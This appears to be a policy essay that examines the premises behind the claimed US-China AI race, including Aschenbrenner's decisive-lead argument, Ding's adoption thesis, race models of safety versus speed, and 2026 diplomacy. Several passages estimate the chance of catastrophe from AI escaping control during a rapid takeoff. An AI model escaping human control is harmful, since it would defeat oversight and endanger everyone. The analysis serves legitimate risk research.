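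The US government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October, according to Zhou, and had not banned Chinese open-weight models. A Senate defence bill would stop the Pentagon from using models by DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others, along with "derivative" models substantially based on them, including through distillation. Nvidia trained its Nemotron models partly on millions of texts generated by DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models. Depending on what "substantially" means, the bill could also stop the Pentagon from using Nemotron, one of the best American open-weight models.

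## The claim of a US-China race, premise by premise

Officials who defend limits on chips, visas and model outputs often say that the United States is in a race with China. A race would give the United States reason to hurry and to distrust China's offers. The claim depends on several assumptions that these officials rarely state.

### What people mean by a race

The most influential version of the claim is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner expected AI systems to take over AI research by about 2027 and to improve so fast that the country that had them would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought American companies guarded their methods so badly that Beijing could steal them, and he wanted the government to run the last stage of development. He also argued that a lead of one or two years,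 rather than one or two months, would let a country slow down for safety at the most dangerous moment.

Five months later, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all mental work. In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race*, its AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance" and compares it to the space race. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Much of the plan is about getting American businesses and allied countries to use American AI.

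By the autumn of 2026 the two presidents were describing the contest differently. Trump had said that the main thing that matters in the AI race is beating China (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xi told Trump at the White House in September that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, and should use their strengths instead of guarding against each other (Xinhua, *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete*, 2026). In November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" of AI (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026).

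Neither man's words are good evidence of what his government is doing. China has fewer chips, so it has more to gain if both sides stop guarding against each other. Trump has talked about winning, but he also told Xi that dialogue on AI was important, according to *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026).

Together these statements rely on five premises:

1. There are two contestants, the United States and China.
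2. Each side's position rests on its own inventions.
3. The leader can keep its lead through secrecy and by denying the rival what it needs.
4. Whoever arrives first gains a lasting advantage.
5. Both sides are trying to reach the same thing.

Few people state all five premises. Aschenbrenner's argument fails if leaders can't keep secrets or if arriving first brings no lasting advantage. The Action Plan depends much less on these two premises, because a country can have the largest AI ecosystem without being the first to build anything.

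### Two countries and many companies

The claim that the race is between two countries is nearly right if it refers to who builds frontier models. The United States and China made 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and no third country was close. Other countries still affect the outcome, most obviously Taiwan, through its chip factories.

But companies train the models, and they compete with companies at home as well as abroad. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three AI companies during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months when the companies race, and 69 months under a common rule that sets that share at the level best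 for all three.

The model includes no Chinese company. If it roughly describes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, they would keep racing even after a complete American victory over China. The model can't prove they would, because Gan took the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then worked out how strong the competition would have to be to produce that figure. It does show that companies can race without a foreign rival, so the threat of China overtaking the US isn't necessarily why American companies move so fast.

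### Shared methods and short leads

Neither country relies only on its own inventions. DeepSeek's V4 combines Chinese methods with others from Montreal, Edinburgh and the United States, and Nvidia trained its Nemotron models with a version of DeepSeek's GRPO. Countries can share methods and still compete, as carmakers do, so this doesn't refute the race claim. But it makes it hard to attribute American leadership to American ideas, and the United States would lose a source of methods if Chinese companies stopped publishing.

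In his essay, Aschenbrenner argued that companies were running out of text to train on, and that the methods then being developed to get past this limit, such as reinforcement learning, were the secrets most worth protecting. Three months after the essay, OpenAI released reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning and kept the recipe secret. It stayed secret only until DeepSeek published its own recipe four months later.

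Withholding chips has probably achieved more, accounting for perhaps two to four months of China's lag, which recent estimates put at four to eight months. In the Associated Press's *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called the gap between the two countries' models "narrow and fragile", but it has lasted since 2023. A leader can therefore keep a lead of some months, but nothing the United States has tried has produced the lead of a year or two that Aschenbrenner wanted as a safety margin.

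### Does the first to arrive stay ahead?

Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which American-led forces with weapons perhaps twenty or thirty years more advanced destroyed a large Iraqi army and suffered few losses. Countries don't normally get that far ahead of a competent rival, but Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could fit decades of progress into a few years, so a short lead in time would be a very large lead in technology.

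The value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up research. If research ran ten times as fast as normal, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress, and at forty times it would equal twenty years. Current evidence falls well short of supporting either figure. Better models do speed up AI research, but Cunningham and colleagues found that the effect was not yet strong enough for progress to feed on itself. New weapons also have to be built and tested, which software can speed up only so far.

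*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, illustrates how the premise can influence people who believe it. In the story, American leaders learn that their AI may be dangerous but feel they must continue or they will "catastrophically lose to China". Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the scenario as speculative science fiction. This criticism is a good reason not to treat the scenario as evidence, but it doesn't show that such a lead is impossible.

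The premise also has a commercial version. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as increasingly a "winner-take-all" contest, in which the first company to reach key capabilities gets a disproportionate share of the rewards. So far the rewards have not gone to one company. OpenAI was well ahead with GPT-4 in early 2023, but three years later it shared the top of the field with Anthropic and Google.

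The atomic bomb gives less support to the idea of a decisive lead. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, eight times as long as a six-month lead, and the Soviet Union still built its own bomb. Defenders of the idea can reply, probably correctly, that Washington could have used its monopoly to stop the Soviet programme and chose not to. But then arriving first gives a lasting advantage only if the leader is willing to use its lead against the rival before the lead runs out, and people who talk about winning the AI race rarely say what the winner would do.

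### Ding's case for adoption

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that national power depends less on who invents a major technology than on who uses it most widely. General-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers raise productivity in many industries, but only after those industries have reorganised around them, which takes decades. The country that gains most is the one with enough ordinary engineers to apply the technology throughout its economy, even if the best scientists live elsewhere.

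Ding's main evidence is historical. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry and had excellent research universities. The United States had weaker science, but its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, its colleges trained large numbers of mechanical engineers, and it became the leading economic power. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected its economy to overtake theirs. Ding argues that it didn't because computers were used more widely in the United States. Ding finds the same pattern in Britain's rise during the first Industrial Revolution.

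If AI follows this pattern, a country six months behind at the frontier could come out ahead by using AI in more of its factories and hospitals. Ding does not predict that China will be that country. In other work he found that China ranks much lower on measures of adopting new technology than on measures of inventing it.

Three cases in two hundred years is a small sample, and each had many causes. Ding's theory also concerns economic growth over decades, while Aschenbrenner's concerns military power over a few years, so they conflict mainly over timing. If AI systems become able to install themselves, rewrite a company's software and train its staff, the supply of engineers will matter less and adoption will go faster than it did with electricity. Without a forty-fold acceleration, though, adoption has time to matter, and the history Ding describes is a better guide than the Gulf War.

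Ding's view is harder on the race metaphor than on chip controls, which also limit how widely a country can use AI.

### Do both sides want the same thing?

Some language in China's official plans supports the race claim. The State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong* AI. The word can mean either AGI or just general-purpose AI, so the statement sounds ambitious or routine depending on the translation.

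China's more recent plans are mostly about using AI. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but sets no target date for AGI. At the same November summit where Trump attacked regulation, Xi urged governments to use AI to upgrade their industries, according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). This emphasis on adoption is much closer to Ding's idea of competition than to Aschenbrenner's.

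Chinese companies sound more like American ones. Liang Wenfeng has said that DeepSeek's aim is AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a starting point and the ultimate goal was superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Such statements also attract investors and recruits, so they are weak evidence of how a company spends its money. The same is true of American companies' statements, though people usually take those at face value.

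In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge argued that there was little public evidence of a Chinese government effort to reach superintelligence first and use it to dominate the world. American executives and officials had claimed there was a race without showing it, and the claim helped them argue against regulation. Ó hÉigeartaigh worried more that the claim could help start a race, because Beijing has a reason to start racing if it sees Washington racing for a decisive advantage.

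Several replies are possible:

- Beijing might keep such a programme secret. This is true, but a lack of evidence can't count in favour of the claim, and a programme on that scale would need chips and power that outsiders look for.
- Aschenbrenner's claim was partly a forecast. He did not think the Chinese leadership had yet grasped the importance of AGI, and he expected it to react strongly when it did. On that reading Ó hÉigeartaigh described the situation before the race and Aschenbrenner the one to come. They would still disagree about whether American racing will be what brings it about.
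- A race does not need a common goal. American companies react to the models that DeepSeek and Moonshot release, whatever Xi intends.

The last reply seems right if "race" means rivalry. Both governments see AI as critical to their economic and military strength, according to AsiaOne's *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026), and Chinese commentators also speak of a race. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July they attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and said that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Ó hÉigeartaigh's doubts hold up better against the stronger claim that both governments are racing towards superintelligence.

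Official vocabulary no longer helps settle this. The White House says the two governments agreed in September to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, so an American official who promises to win at super intelligence may mean only AI in general. In November Xi was still saying "artificial intelligence".

### Trading safety for speed

Much of this debate stems from the fear that competitors will skip safety work to save time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford, modeled this possibility in *Racing to the Precipice*, published as a journal article in 2016.

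Each team in the model has a capability c, which is a matter of luck, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is

score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds the AI. With probability s the AI works, and otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if another team wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The variable e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

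Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best one leads the next by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of slightly less than s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. It is therefore content to lose as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader picks the safest level that still wins, so s is Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

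A bigger lead therefore allows more safety, as Aschenbrenner said, and so does less hostility between competitors. Armstrong and colleagues also found that having more teams can increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Better information about who is ahead can increase it too, which is a concern because the AI field publishes rankings every week.

### What a six-month lead buys

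In the model, a leader whose rivals copy its advances in six months can spend more than six months on safety without losing first place, unless the rivals are bitter enemies. If full precautions take twelve months, a six-month lead means Δ = 0.5.

| Enmity e | Safety work with a six-month lead | Chance of disaster | Safety work with a three-month lead | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 50% | 3 months | 75% |
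| 0.75 | 8 months | 33% | 4 months | 67% |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 0% | 6 months | 50% |

In the middle row, the leader takes eight months even though its rival could finish in six. To finish first, the rival would have to do less than two months of safety work, which would give it less than a one-in-six chance of avoiding disaster, so it does at least as well by letting the leader win.

The six-month limit also assumes that copying starts on the day of the discovery. If a rival can start copying only when the leader releases a model, the leader can test an unreleased model for as long as it likes, unless the rival makes the same discovery independently. A rival that only copies can catch up with the leader but never overtake it. Chinese companies do invent frontier methods, so the United States does face a limit, though perhaps not exactly six months.

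Time that a leader uses for extra safety work on one model is no longer available for the next. A six-month lead is gone by the third model if the leader puts two months of extra safety work into each one while its rival does none.

Whether six months of safety work is enough is a separate question, and Gan's model allows a rough answer. In it, a full-speed takeoff adds up to a total danger of 1.39, which corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe (1 − e^(−1.39)). Each month of safety research at the usual rate reduces all later danger by about 8%. Six extra months before the takeoff would multiply it by 0.60:

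1 − e^(−1.39 × 0.60) ≈ 56%

If the leader also moved all its compute for capability research to safety research for those six months, safety learning would run about 2.2 times as fast and the chance would fall to about 37%. This calculation ignores any danger during the pause itself and assumes that the pause doesn't change the takeoff that follows. The 75% is a judgement from the AI Futures Project's scenario, and Gan also reports results for 25%. On these numbers, a six-month lead is valuable but still leaves substantial risk.

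### What later models change

*Racing to the Precipice* models a race with one round, in which any disaster harms every developer. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many steps, in which unsafe developers move faster and avoid the cost of precautions but bear the risk themselves. The results depend on how long the race is. When the prize is close, developers who ignore safety tend to win, but rules that force everyone to be careful help society only for some levels of risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds that the conflict between developers' incentives and society's interest is weaker when a few developers have many more connections and more influence than the rest.

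*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies how the incentives to race change when companies promise in advance to give away much of any enormous profit. The promise lowers the value of winning and, if rivals or the public share the money, makes losing easier to accept.

Gan separates two reasons for racing. Companies want to get there before their rivals, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates for all of them. Removing competition before the other reason closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, competition accounts for 65% of the gap when the starting danger is 75%, and 44% when it is 25%. A treaty that only ended the rivalry would therefore leave part of the gap.

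Some evidence now comes from experiments with people as well as from mathematical models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants in a race game responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position, and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. The participants were not governments, and their losses were presumably small. But if the result carries over, a policy that keeps China behind could make Chinese developers less careful, which matters to Americans if the danger is shared.

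### One finding and three policies

People cite the same finding, that rivals catch up within months, to argue for going faster, for stricter export controls and for agreements between states, but the finding alone doesn't establish any of these conclusions.

The argument for speed is that a country with rivals close behind has no time to slow down. It holds only if a lead of a few months has lasting value and hurrying is less dangerous than losing. Going faster also may not lengthen the lead in months. The frontier rises about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so a six-month lead equals about seven points. If American companies doubled their pace and China still took six months to copy them, the lead would grow to 14 points but would still be six months. That would help if the gap in points mattered, but it would not give a country more time to make its models safe.

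The case for stricter denial holds only if the remaining routes can be closed. Business Standard reports that the Nvidia scandal has encouraged members of Congress who want a harder line on China to push again for stricter export controls. Governments can act against rented chips and fraudulent accounts, but they can do very little about a rival that can reproduce a method after hearing only that it works. Aschenbrenner's safety argument for denial also assumes that the leader will use the extra months for safety. If three American companies are racing each other, they will probably use that time to compete, unless some rule binds all three.

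The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on research speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before under the Accord. In Gan's model, making every company spend a quarter of its compute on safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 54%, while a common rule on research speed cuts it to about 4%.

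The case for agreements between states starts from the limited value of a six-month lead, which a state could give up without losing much. Restraint by one side also achieves far less than a common rule, since the others slow down only partly. But an agreement requires each government to prefer a safe draw to a risky win, which in Armstrong's terms means enmity must be well below 1. Each side must also be able to check on the other. Large data centres are visible from space and draw a lot of power, so inspectors could count chips more easily than they could track ideas. As methods improve, though, a given number of chips can do more, so a limit on chips would have to fall every year to keep the same effect.

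Fast enough copying could even remove the reason to race. Gan considers a world in which every company publishes its findings at once. No company can get ahead by hurrying, and each bears all the danger its research adds, so they all slow to the coordinated pace. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, a small lead is the most dangerous kind, because a team can still win by cutting corners. A six-month copying delay is much closer to their case than to Gan's, because the leader has reason to fear being caught and the lead is still worth competing for. Gan's model also covers only the danger of AI escaping control. It leaves out the danger that publishing everything would give criminals and hostile armies the same capabilities.

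*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing would make it much harder for the US and China to cooperate on essential safety research, and that it encourages secrecy, which hampers public debate about the risks. The two governments have nevertheless made some progress. In May 2026 they agreed to start an official dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* At a summit in September they added a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit.

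In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the promise Xi and President Biden made in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise limits how fast anyone builds AI or includes a way to check compliance.
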